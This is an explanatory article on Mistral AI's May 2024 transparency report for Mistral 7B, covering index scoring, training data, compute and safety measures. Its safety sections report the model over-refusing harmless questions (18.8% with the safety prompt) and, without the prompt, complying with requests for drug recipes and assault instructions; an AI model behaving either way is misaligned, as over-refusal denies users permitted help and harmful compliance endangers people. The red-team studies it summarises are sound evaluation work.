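# Mistral AI's Transparency Report on Mistral 7B for the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index

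## What is the report, and how was it made and scored?

In May 2024, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT published a transparency report in which the French company Mistral AI answers 100 questions about what went into its language model Mistral 7B, how the company tested it, and on what terms people may use it. The report is part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the index), which scores AI developers on how much they make public about their main model. A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to many uses. Mistral scored 55 out of 100.

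### Mistral 7B

Mistral, a Paris start-up, released Mistral 7B, its first model, on 27 September 2023. In its release post, *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company said the model had 7.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and reported that it beat Llama 2 13B, a Meta model nearly twice as large, on every benchmark Mistral ran. The model was released with open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. Its Apache 2.0 licence places no restrictions on use or reproduction beyond attribution, according to The Next Web's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023).

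Mistral also sold access to the model through its API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model running on Mistral's machines. The company released two updates, versions 0.2 and 0.3, and retired the model from the API on 30 March 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B 0.3*. Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, customers can no longer reach a retired model through the API. Retirement does not affect copies people have already downloaded, and Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B*, the page for the original version, still links to the weights.

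### The 100 indicators

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, worth one point each. The researchers group them into three domains, ranging from what goes into building a model to who uses it, and divide the domains into 23 subdomains.

| Domain | Indicators | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (what went into the model) | 32 | data, data labour, data access, compute, methods, data mitigations |
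| Model (the model itself) | 33 | model basics, model access, capabilities, limitations, risks, model mitigations, trustworthiness, inference |
| Downstream (release and use) | 35 | distribution, usage policy, model behaviour policy, user interface, user data protection, model updates, feedback, impact, downstream documentation |

Every indicator counts equally, so a company earns as much for stating what kind of input its model takes as for publishing the carbon emissions from training it. The index awards points only for disclosure, so a developer that publishes poor test results gets the same point as one that publishes excellent ones. The researchers stress in the project's repository, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, that the index is not a benchmark of the usual kind, in which models compete on a common task.

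The indicators date from the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (October 2023). For that edition, the researchers searched the internet themselves for what ten developers had made public, scored what they found, and let the developers contest the scores, which eight did. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. Mistral was not among the ten, so it has no 2023 score to compare with its 55 in May 2024.

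For the second edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, kept the 100 indicators and the standard for each, but asked the companies to report the information instead of searching for it themselves. They made this change partly because a search can miss information, and because a sentence in a company's documentation may relate to an indicator so indirectly that scoring it is subjective. Searching also adds considerably to the cost of producing the index, which the researchers consider the most fundamental drawback. Finally, a search can find only what a company has already published, whereas a company that fills in a report can add to it. The researchers call such an addition new information, and transparency reports mark it as a "new disclosure", meaning that the information was not public before the 2024 process began.

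One drawback of the change is that a zero in Mistral's report can mean either that Mistral withheld information or that nobody there thought to mention it. In 2023 the researchers had several times found material in a company's documents that satisfied an indicator, although the company did not think so. In 2024 they gave no point when a company said nothing. Bommasani and colleagues noticed many cases in which a developer seemed to have misunderstood an indicator and so left out relevant information.

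### From request to publication

The researchers wrote to the leadership of 19 companies between December 2023 and January 2024. Fourteen agreed to take part, while 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI did not. Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha became the first companies headquartered in the European Union to enter the index.

In February 2024, each of the 14 developers submitted a report covering all 100 indicators and named its flagship model, the only model on which the researchers would score the developer.

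In March, two researchers independently scored every indicator for every developer, a total of 1,400 yes-or-no decisions. They agreed on 85.3% and settled the other 206 by discussion. Two people awarding points at random to 58% of indicators, the final average score, would agree about half the time. Agreement of 85% is well above that, but it still means the researchers initially disagreed on an average of around 15 indicators per company. The rate covers all 14 developers together and may have been higher or lower for Mistral.

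In April the researchers sent the scored reports back to the companies, which contested some of the scores. This exchange took place over several weeks by email and video meetings, compared with two weeks in 2023. A company could gain a point it had missed by clarifying an answer or disclosing more information. The companies then checked their reports and approved them for release, according to the index's own page, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The reports published in May are therefore the product of a negotiation and differ from what the companies submitted in February.

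Bommasani and colleagues thank three people from Mistral: chief executive Arthur Mensch, William El Sayed and Nicolas Schuhl. They say the thanks only record who was involved and don't imply any endorsement by the people named. Similarly, Mistral approved the release of its own report without committing itself to the view that 55 was the right score.

### How to read an entry

Each indicator has its own entry in the report, with the score and five other parts. For example, the point for "Hardware owner", one of the seven compute indicators, depends on whether the developer has named the organisation that owns the main hardware on which it built the model.

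- **Disclosure** is the company's answer, as it stood at the end of the April exchange.
- **Note** explains how the researchers score the indicator, and so what counts as an answer.
- **References** point to earlier literature on why the subject matters. They are not evidence for what the company has said.
- **Justification** is the researchers' reason for the score. It matters most where a company offered something useful and still got no point.
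- **New disclosure** marks whether the information became public only through the index.

Mistral wrote the disclosures and the researchers wrote the justifications, so a reader who confuses the two will attribute one's views to the other. Disclosures that scored zero are also worth reading, because some are informative even though they were insufficient to earn a point. The 2024 reports include such answers, which the 2023 edition had no place for.

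Bommasani and colleagues also use hardware ownership to explain their strictest rule, which is that a disclosure must be explicit. A developer must state who owns the machines, even if it may think the answer is obvious. The release post for Mistral 7B helps show why the rule is useful. In it, Mistral AI thanked CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, for round-the-clock help with "our cluster", and thanked the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer run by the Italian centre CINECA, for their resources. It is unclear from the post whether CoreWeave or Mistral owned the cluster, or how much of the work ran on Leonardo. Two readers might guess differently, and the researchers wanted anyone to be able to repeat the scoring and get the same result.

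### Where the scoring is lenient

The researchers say they were otherwise generous. They usually rounded up when an answer seemed to deserve half a point, and they read the company's documents deferentially in unclear cases. They concede that some scores may be higher than the documentation warrants, and say they may set a stricter standard in later editions.

Many indicators also give the point to a company that says plainly that it does not do the thing in question. For example, a developer that hired no outside workers to label data can earn points on data labour by saying so. This is defensible, since such a statement is real information and often hard to get from a company. But it means that points in a subdomain can come from either a detailed account of a practice or a statement that there is none, and the total does not distinguish the two.

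A company can also lose points under this rule if it has nothing to report but doesn't say so. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers of open models often lost points on model mitigations, the measures a developer builds into a model to reduce its risks, because they never stated that they had applied none. Some companies asked the researchers to mark certain indicators "not applicable" to their kind of business, but the researchers couldn't because the scoring allowed only yes or no.

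### Why Mistral 7B?

In 2023 the researchers chose which model to score for each developer, but in 2024 they let each company choose its own flagship, with guidance that it should combine "greatest resource expenditure, most advanced capabilities, and greatest societal impact". Mistral chose Mistral 7B, which is hard to reconcile with the first two criteria.

By the time the reports were due, Mistral had released two stronger models. Mixtral 8x7B came out on 8 December 2023, also with open weights under Apache 2.0. Three days later Mistral opened its API with three text-generation models, which it ranked in the announcement, Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023). Mistral 7B, offered as mistral-tiny, was the "most cost-effective" and worked only in English. Mixtral, offered as mistral-small, handled five languages and code. The top-ranked model was mistral-medium, a prototype that Mistral called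 its "highest-quality endpoint" (an endpoint is an API address where customers reach a given model). Mistral used the same phrase for mistral-medium in its transparency report, so the report on its supposed flagship mentions a better Mistral model.

The table shows Mistral's range of models at the end of February 2024. MT-Bench is a test that scores chat models out of ten, and the results come from Mistral itself.

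| Model | Released | Weights | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | open | 7.6 (version 0.2, tuned for chat) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 December 2023 | open | 8.3 |
| mistral-medium | 11 December 2023 | not public | 8.6 |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | not public | not given at launch |

The choice of Mistral 7B looks oddest beside Mistral Large. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) introduced Mistral Large as "our new flagship model", and the entry for that day in Mistral AI's *Changelog* also uses the word "flagship". Microsoft, which offered the model to its own cloud customers, called it Mistral's flagship too. The launch came in the last days of the month in which the reports were due, so Mistral may well have sent its answers before then. The deadline seems to have been somewhat flexible, though, because the researchers scored Anthropic on Claude 3, which came out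 only in March. The choice is odd even without Mistral Large, since Mixtral and mistral-medium had both been available since December.

There is less evidence about resources. In *Mixtral of experts*, the programmer Simon Willison gave the size of the Mixtral download as 87 gigabytes. Mistral 7B's 7.3 billion parameters take up about 15 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A larger model does not always cost more to train, but a sixfold difference makes it unlikely that Mistral spent most of the money on Mistral 7B.

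Mistral has a case on the remaining criterion, societal impact. Mistral 7B had been free to download for over two months before Mixtral came out, it was small enough to run on modest hardware, and Microsoft had put it in its Azure catalogue in November 2023. It may have been the Mistral model that most people had used. The guidance set no weights for the three criteria, so a company that gave reach the most weight could name Mistral 7B in good faith.

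Companies chose which flagship model to be scored on. Bommasani and colleagues write that because each developer is scored on a single model, it might pick its most transparent one to raise its score. They say they know too little about a company's operations to check that its chosen flagship is its most significant model.

Choosing Mistral 7B over mistral-medium very probably helped Mistral's score. The index has indicators for a model's size, its architecture and outside access to the full model, and Mistral had published the size, architecture and weights of Mistral 7B. Its announcement of mistral-medium gave a few test results and a list of languages, but not the model's size or architecture. However, a company trying to raise its score had no obvious reason to choose Mistral 7B over Mixtral, which was newer and stronger and also had open weights under the same licence. No public source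 establishes why Mistral chose the older model. The 55 points cover only what Mistral disclosed about its smallest and oldest model, and they do not apply to the models it was by then selling as its best.

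## What does the report say about training data, labour and compute?

Mistral earned 15 of the 32 upstream points, which cover what went into building Mistral 7B. Seven of the 15 come from a single statement about labour. Data and compute (the computing power used in training) account for 17 of the 32 points, and Mistral earned three of them.

| Subdomain | What the indicators cover | Points |
|---|---|---|
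| Data | size, sources, creators, selection, curation, augmentation, harmful content, copyright, licences, personal information | 2 of 10 |
| Data labour | use of workers, employer, location, wages, instructions, protections, third-party partners | 7 of 7 |
| Data access | whether outsiders can search or obtain the data | 0 of 2 |
| Compute | amount, duration, hardware, hardware owner, energy, carbon, wider environmental impact | 1 of 7 |
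| Methods | training stages, their objectives, software frameworks, other dependencies | 4 of 4 |
| Data mitigations | steps to protect privacy and copyright | 1 of 2 |

The four points for methods are the least surprising, because developers averaged 79% in that subdomain and a general description of the training stages reveals little to competitors.

### Training data

The developer of a model like Mistral 7B first pre-trains it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns to predict what comes next. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant.

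Mistral said it filtered personal information, duplicates and harmful content out of its data. It also cited its work with Thorn, a US non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for responsible technology. The two organisations announced their joint commitments with Mistral and other AI companies in April 2024, about seven months after Mistral 7B came out, so the collaboration is better evidence about Mistral's later models than about Mistral 7B's training data.

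Mistral did not disclose how much training data it used, where the data came from, who created it, how the company selected it, or its copyright status and licences. The two points Mistral scored for data were for harmful content and for augmentation, which means adding to the data, for instance with text written by another model.

Mistral received no point for its answer on curation, the work of cleaning and organising data. The researchers ask for the curation procedure for every data source, and Mistral could not have met that standard because it had named no sources for its pre-training data. It also received no data point for filtering personal information. That indicator concerns whether the data include personal information, and a reader can't tell what remains after filtering just from knowing that a company runs a filter.

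Bommasani and colleagues found that 13 of the 14 developers, including Mistral, scored zero on creators, copyright, licences and personal information. The exception was the group behind the coding model StarCoder. Mistral's silence on size, sources, selection and curation is harder to excuse, because IBM scored on all four. Developers also rarely gave outsiders access to their data, scoring 7% on average. The researchers put this down to the risk of legal claims over copyrighted, private or illegal material in the data.

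Mistral AI has disclosed a little more about fine-tuning. In its October 2023 paper on the model, it wrote that it had made the chat version, Mistral 7B – Instruct, using instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. It added, "No proprietary data or training tricks were utilized". It did not name the datasets, and Hugging Face hosts a great many, so readers can't tell which ones it used.

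Elsewhere in the transparency report, Mistral mentions "model feedback datasets" and a judge model, which rates another model's answers. If Mristral ran the judge itself, the ratings were its own data, which is hard to reconcile with "no proprietary data". The two statements are compatible if others produced and published the ratings. The statements may also refer to different versions of the model. The chat version in the paper scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, while version 0.2 scored 7.6 a couple of months later, so Mistral had evidently changed something. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without the names of the datasets.

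### Data labour

Mistral received a perfect score on data labour because the researchers counted its statement that it used no outside workers towards all seven indicators. The oddest case is wages, where Mistral scored 1 even though its disclosure field reads "Not disclosed". One can reasonably infer that a company with no outside workers paid them no wages, but the researchers refused to make similar inferences about hardware ownership.

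Two other companies show how little the score reflects the amount of information disclosed. Of the developers that used outside workers, only Stability AI, which makes image and video models, disclosed what it paid them. It also got seven out of seven. Aleph Alpha explained that its data workers were its own employees in Germany, protected by German labour law, and it got five. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the average labour score falls from 50% to 36% without Mistral, Microsoft and the StarCoder group, which all said they used no outside data labour.

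The statement is believable. Pre-training on raw text doesn't require anyone to label it, and Mistral AI called the chat version "a simple and preliminary demonstration" that others could easily fine-tune the model. But the statement leaves out any work by Mistral's own staff and by whoever made the public datasets. People often write or rate the examples in such datasets, sometimes for pay, and a company that downloads the result benefits from their work without hiring them.

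The point for third-party partners is the weakest of the seven. The indicator covers outside involvement at any stage of development, not only in data work, and Mistral answered that it had no partners. In the same report, Mistral named CoreWeave as the owner of the hardware and described working with Thorn and All Tech Is Human. It had also thanked CoreWeave and CINECA when it released the model. CoreWeave could be considered a supplier rather than a partner, but that is harder to argue for CINECA, a public computing centre that Mistral thanked for contributing resources. Mistral would have earned the same point by naming these organisations, and its answer would have been more accurate.

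### Compute

Mistral disclosed only one thing about compute, that CoreWeave owned the hardware. The company's release post had left the owner unclear, and the role of CINECA's supercomputer, Leonardo, is still unclear. Mistral did not disclose the type or number of chips, how long training took, the total computation, the energy used or the carbon emitted.

Outsiders can often work out some of this for themselves. The standard estimate is

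training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Mistral 7B, each trillion tokens of training therefore required about

6 × 7.3 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10²² operations.

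The parameter count is reliable, because the dimensions in Mistral's paper give a total of about 7.2 billion, but the number of training tokens is missing. With 2 trillion tokens, which is what Meta used for Llama 2, training compute would be 8.8 × 10²² operations. With 8 trillion it would be 3.5 × 10²³. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission uses 10²³ operations as an indicative threshold for treating a language model as "general-purpose" under the EU AI Act. Mistral 7B would cross that threshold at about 2.3 trillion tokens, but nobody outside the company can say whether it was trained on that many.

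A second way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time and by the speed at which the chips ran, but Mistral withheld those numbers too.

By contrast, Writer, an American company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed that it trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Training took 8.2 × 10²³ operations and 812 megawatt-hours of electricity, and emitted 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

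Writer's figures are detailed enough for a reader to check them against each other and find a mistake, which isn't possible with Mistral's answers. Writer also gave a total of 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips running for 74 days comes to 1.8 million. The larger number looks right because it implies that each chip ran at about 40% of its rated maximum speed, which is normal in training, while the smaller one implies an implausible 80%.

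With the token count alone, readers could have used Writer's figures to make a crude estimate of Mistral's energy use and emissions. If Mistral's chips and electricity supply were similar to Writer's, training on each trillion tokens would have used about 43 megawatt-hours and emitted about 11 tonnes. The hardware may have been quite different, but the estimate would at least have given the right order of magnitude.

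### What Mistral has disclosed since

Mistral did not submit a report for the December 2025 edition of the index. The researchers compiled one on a newer model, Mistral Medium 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a help page on which the company wrote, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral scored zero on all 20 data indicators and on all nine covering compute and its environmental impact.

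The zeros include matters on which Mistral had scored in 2024, such as who provided the compute, who worked on the data and what the stages of training were. Some of this decline has to do with the process, because the indicators had changed, the model was different, and nobody at Mistral was filling in the answers. The refusal to discuss training data, however, was company policy. Mistral AI says on a later version of the help page that this secrecy protects its intellectual property and helps to "maintain model quality". The intellectual property reason is easy to understand, but it is less clear how disclosing what is in a dataset would make the model worse.

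Mistral has disclosed more about its environmental impact. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle study of a much larger model, Mistral Large 2. Mistral conducted the study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The totals were 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water, and mineral and metal depletion equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony. A 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, accounted for 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water.

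The study is broader than Writer's disclosure because it includes the impact of making servers as well as the electricity they use. Mistral calls the results a first approximation and notes that it had to estimate the impact of making the chips, for which no reliable inventory exists.

The study does not give a figure for training alone. Mistral presents the totals as the footprint of training as of January 2025, "after 18 months of usage", but it released Mistral Large 2 only in July 2024, so it is unclear what the 18 months refer to. In *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, a post named after Mistral's, Willison praised the level of detail but criticised the company for not separating training from use. Together, the two account for 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water. Mistral itself lists the impact of training a model first among the figures it thinks developers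 could be required to publish.

Readers also can't scale the results down to Mistral 7B. Mistral found that a model's footprint is roughly proportional to its size, but only when models generate the same number of tokens. Readers can't use that finding to work out how long Mistral trained the smaller model. The study also earned no points in the 2025 index. The researchers cite it in the entries on energy, carbon and water, but it covers a different model from the one they were scoring.

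Mistral has also begun to give some hardware figures. It said in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) that it had trained its largest model, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It had withheld this kind of number for Mistral 7B. The announcement doesn't include the training time, so readers still can't calculate the compute from chips and days.

### The EU training-data summaries

The biggest change on data came from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

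Mistral was slow to comply. When it launched the Mistral 3 models in December 2025, it published only a short passage on training data, which the European think tank Open Future reproduces in full in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). The passage mentions public information from the internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data and material from users of Mistral's products. Open Future judged that it fell far short of what the template requires, and made the same complaint about OpenAI and Google. In early 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found that no major provider had yet published a summary.

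Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), now available, covers Ministral 3 3B, a small model from the December launch. Its "last update" field is dated 31 July 2025, four months before the model came out. This is presumably a mistake for 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began.

Despite the company's stated policy of not disclosing its datasets, the summary contains several things that Mistral withheld in 2024:

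- **Size.** Mistral used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and between one million and one billion images.
- **Public sources.** It names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and describes its other public datasets only by type.
- **Crawling.** It ran its own crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, until July 2025.
- **User data.** It trained on data from users of its other products who had not opted out.
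- **Synthetic data.** It used text generated by its own models, including Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3, and bought more from other companies.

The data size is only a lower bound, because "more than 10 trillion" is the top band on the form. It is of limited help with the compute estimate, because Mistral also lists Mistral Small 3.1 as a model that Ministral depends on, and some of the compute may have gone into training that model.

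Mistral also wrote in the summary that some of the data were "human-curated by third-party providers". So people outside the company now work on its training data, and the statement that earned seven points in 2024 would not be true of this model. Mistral doesn't say who these people are, where they live or what they earn, and the EU template has no field for any of this.

Other answers are evasive. Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders, Mistral ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and wrote that it concludes "data access agreements" with them. It put "NA" in the field for the names of its crawlers. Mistral says that its crawlers respect robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what crawlers may visit, but a website owner can't use that file to block Mistral specifically without knowing the crawlers' names.

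The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, assessed the summary on 4 August 2026. Its *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) gives the summary 58% for transparency and 59% for usefulness, a grade C on both. Crawled data got the lowest transparency score, 40%, partly because Mistral described the kinds of websites it had crawled instead of listing domains. The section on data processing got 100%. In it, Mistral described filters, deduplication and safety classifiers, much as it had in the account that received no points for curation in 2024. The percentages measure how well Mistral filled in the form, not how much of its data is now public.

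A C is typical among the large companies. AI Accountability Lab criticised Mistral by name over the crawlers in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), but gave it credit for publishing a separate summary for each model. No provider had listed the websites it crawled. More detail is possible, since models from Pleias, a much smaller French developer, have an A+ on both measures in *GPAI Training Transparency*, the group's running list of grades. All five Mistral summaries on the list have a C, and the group considers two more, for the coding models Devstral 2 and Devstral Small, to be missing.

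Mistral 7B is not on the list. Mistral isn't late, because providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for general-purpose models that were on the EU market before August 2025. If it trained the model on fewer than about 2.3 trillion tokens, it may never have to publish one. Microsoft has already published a summary for Phi-2, the model on which it was scored in May 2024, and this is among the 80 summaries that the AI Accountability Lab has found.

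## What does the report say about risks, safeguards and use after release?

Mistral earned 19 of the 33 points for the model itself and 21 of the 35 for its release and use. It got full marks for describing what Mistral 7B is, how outsiders can access it and what it does well, but only five of the 17 points for describing what the model does badly, what harm it could do and what Mistral did about that.

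| Subdomain | What the indicators cover | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Model basics | input, output, components, size, architecture, documentation | 6 of 6 |
| Model access | whether and how outsiders can use or obtain the model | 3 of 3 |
| Capabilities | description, examples, test results, repeatability, outside tests | 5 of 5 |
| Limitations | description, examples, outside tests | 1 of 3 |
| Risks | description, examples, tests for unintentional and intentional harm, repeatability, outside tests | 1 of 7 |
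| Model mitigations | description, examples, test results, repeatability, outside tests | 3 of 5 |
| Trustworthiness | tests of qualities such as robustness and reliability, repeatability | 0 of 2 |
| Inference | time and computing power needed to run the model | 0 of 2 |

Most of the 14 points in the first three rows come from the open weights and the published paper, which includes results on a dozen benchmarks. The zero for inference is a little surprising, since Mistral AI promoted the model partly on its speed. But the paper gives only relative figures, such as running twice as fast as a standard design on 16,000-token texts, and the index requires developers to report how long a stated task takes on stated hardware.

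### Limitations and risks

Mistral's one point for limitations also came from the open weights, which let outsiders download the model and look for weaknesses. Mistral got no point for describing a limitation, although its paper contains one, perhaps because nobody there thought of it as an answer to the question. Mistral AI estimated that on reasoning tests Mistral 7B performs like a Llama 2 model more than three times its size. On tests of factual knowledge it matches one only 1.9 times its size, probably because a small model can't store as many facts. This matters to anyone who wants to use the model to look things up.

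The report's largest gap is on risks. The indicators distinguish unintentional harm, such as biased or toxic answers to innocent questions, from intentional harm, such as fraud by someone misusing the model. Bommasani and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 developers described risks, but only five had evaluated unintentional harm and only four intentional harm. Developers tended to disclose what took the least work. Trustworthiness scores were also low across the industry, averaging 29%.

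### The safety prompt

The main safeguard Mistral reported was a safety prompt, which is a system prompt (an instruction that an application places before the user's input). It is four sentences long and tells the model, among other things, to "avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". The prompt doesn't change the model itself and has no effect unless someone adds it.

Mistral seems to have created the safety prompt in response to outside criticism. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that the chat version of Mistral 7B would give recipes for illegal drugs and detailed instructions for violent assault. They shared its unsafe answers with Mistral. They write that the company shortly afterwards added a release note stating that the model was intentionally unmoderated, and created the safety prompt as a moderated alternative.

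Mistral AI describes the safety prompt in section 5 of its paper, which covers safeguards for public-facing applications. It tested the chat version with this prompt on 175 unsafe requests and reported that the model declined all of them.

A safety prompt can also make a model less useful, so Mistral measured the effect on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks a model's answers to 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. The chat version scored 6.84 with no system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with the one Meta had written for Llama 2. Scores varied by less than 0.1 between runs, so the drop with Mistral's prompt is small but larger than that variation. It also puts the model below the chat version of Llama 2 13B, which had an official score of 6.65.

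Mistral reported a 100% refusal rate with the safety prompt but gave no rate without it, so a reader can't tell how many of the 175 requests the model would have declined anyway. The paper doesn't include the requests, explain who judged the answers, or describe any attempt to get round the prompt by rephrasing a request. A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures on other requests. If the 175 requests had been a random sample of unsafe requests, a model that failed on 1.7% of such requests would still have had about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score.

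### Independent tests

Two studies independent of Mistral tested the chat version in late 2023, with and without the safety prompt. Röttger and colleagues wrote 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill time at an airport. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) used 100 blunt requests about self-harm, violence, illegal goods, fraud and child abuse. In both studies, people judged every answer. Three researchers worked on both, so the studies are not independent of each other.

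| Test of the chat version | Without the safety prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI: failed to decline (175 unsafe prompts) | not given | 0% |
| Vidgen and colleagues: unsafe answers (100 unsafe prompts) | 49% | 10% |
| Röttger and colleagues: complied in full (200 unsafe questions) | 64% | 3.5% |
| Röttger and colleagues: refused at least in part (250 harmless questions) | 1.6% | 18.8% |

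(In one sentence Vidgen and colleagues give 46% instead of 49%, but their results for the five subjects average 49%.)

Mistral says in the transparency report that the model "will decline users' requests". With the safety prompt, the model did decline most unsafe requests. Without it, the model gave an unsafe answer about half the time in one study and complied even more often in the other. Mistral's answer is also hard to reconcile with its release note, where it called the model intentionally unmoderated.

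The safety prompt clearly works, but not as well as Mistral's test suggested. A 10% failure rate is too far from zero to be due to chance. The two tests used different requests and formats. Vidgen and colleagues marked the safety prompt and the user's question with plain-text labels so that all 15 models in their study got the same input, which may have weakened the prompt's effect on Mistral 7B. Röttger and colleagues found that the prompt also worked inconsistently. With it on, the model refused to justify discrimination against Romani or non-binary people, but readily justified discrimination against disabled or trans people.

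The prompt also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Mistral AI's paper suggested otherwise with a single example. When asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, Mistral 7B explained the command, while Llama 2 declined to help. Röttger and colleagues found that Mistral 7B made the same kind of mistake as Llama 2 in other cases, such as when a film director wanted to blow up a fake hospital. Mistral's prompt was still less restrictive than Meta's, as the company had said. The largest Llama 2 model, with its original system prompt, refused about 60% of the harmless questions at least in part. GPT-4 did better than Mistral 7B on both counts, refusing 8.4% of the harmless questions and all but one of the unsafe ones.

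These tests covered the first chat version, and the results may not hold for versions 0.2 and 0.3. They are also most relevant to ordinary applications, where a business adds the safety prompt and its customers can't remove it. Someone who wants to misuse a downloaded copy can leave the prompt out, so only the results without the prompt apply in that case.

### The model as moderator

Section 5 describes a second safeguard, which Mistral AI calls self-reflection. Given a separate prompt, the model classifies a user's message or its own answer as either acceptable or belonging to one of three categories: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine or law.

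Mistral tested this on its own set of ordinary and adversarial prompts and reported a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6%, counting acceptable prompts as positives. This means that 99.4% of the prompts the model passed were acceptable, and that it wrongly flagged 4.4% of all acceptable prompts.

Those false alarms matter more in practice than in the test because the test set was balanced between good and bad prompts, and real traffic usually isn't. If one message in a hundred were unacceptable, then out of 10,000 messages the model would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 436, so about four in five flags would be mistaken.

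Vidgen and colleagues got much worse results when they used Mistral's moderation prompt to judge the 3,000 answers in their study. The prompt was right 45% of the time, whereas calling every answer safe would have been right 80% of the time. It correctly labelled 75% of the unsafe answers but only 38% of the safe ones. This was a harder task than Mistral's, because all the questions were unsafe and only the answers differed. When the researchers supplied the questions alone, the prompt flagged 89 out of 100. It may therefore have flagged some answers because of the question, even when the answer was a polite refusal.

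### Two puzzles in the scoring

Mistral received the point for evaluating its mitigations, based on Section 5, but not the point for evaluating unintentional harm. This looks odd because the usual way to test a safeguard is to measure harm. The most likely explanation is that the 175 prompts were requests for harmful content, so they tested deliberate misuse and not whether the model gives biased or toxic answers to people who mean no harm.

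The point that Mistral did get is harder to justify. Evaluating a safeguard requires knowing what happens without it, and Mistral gave before-and-after figures only for usefulness. According to the criteria in Stanford CRFM's report on Mistral, the researchers ask in the 2025 index for risk evaluation results from before and after a developer applies its mitigations. Section 5 would not have met that standard.

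It is also unclear why Mistral's open weights earned it the point for outside evaluation of limitations but not the one for outside evaluation of mitigations. The safety prompt is public too, so outsiders can also test it. The rule that disclosures must be explicit may explain the difference. Mistral could have cited the study by Vidgen and colleagues, which first appeared in November 2023 and tested this prompt.

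### Use after release

In the downstream domain, Mistral earned five of seven points for distribution, two of five for its usage policy, two of three for feedback and one of seven for impact. It earned 11 of 13 points in the other five subdomains, which cover matters such as user data, model updates and documentation.

These scores reflect different arrangements for API customers and people who downloaded the weights. API customers had to accept Mistral's terms of service, and Mistral kept their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. People who downloaded the weights only had to comply with the Apache licence, and Mistral did not monitor their copies.

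Mistral could not have answered some of the questions about impact for downloaded copies, because it had no way of knowing how many people were running them, in which countries or for what purpose. Bommasani and colleagues report that none of the 14 developers, including those that kept their weights private, scored on affected individuals, affected market sectors, usage reports or geographic statistics. They add that developers generally don't know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them monitor use and share the information.

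On its own API, though, Mistral was the business deploying the model. It held a month of prompts and outputs and presumably had billing records, so it could have reported the number of requests, its customers' countries, or how often it suspended accounts for breaking the rules. These figures would have left out downloaded copies, but readers would have learned something about use, and the researchers were inclined to give full credit for partial answers.

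The strangest downstream point is for summarising user feedback. Mistral got it even though the disclosure field reads "Not disclosed". The same happened with the point for wages, but the inference that might justify that point doesn't work for feedback. A scoring mistake seems more likely than a deliberate award. Bommasani and colleagues do give points to developers that explicitly state they don't share certain information, but if "Not disclosed" counted as such a statement, Mistral could have earned points on training data by writing the same thing.

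### Safety and use in the 2025 index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) added indicators on usage data and monitoring, so the disclosures are a better basis for comparison with 2024 than the scores.

Open weights do not seem to fully explain why Mistral discloses little about use, because it also disclosed little about Mistral Medium 3, the model in the 2025 report, whose weights it did not release. Stanford CRFM found no figures for the number of queries, the countries they came from or the split between consumers and businesses. Mistral had mentioned "millions" of Le Chat users, which was too vague to score. It had also written that defence departments in several countries trusted it, but it had not listed its largest government contracts. The researchers worked without Mistral's help and may have missed something.

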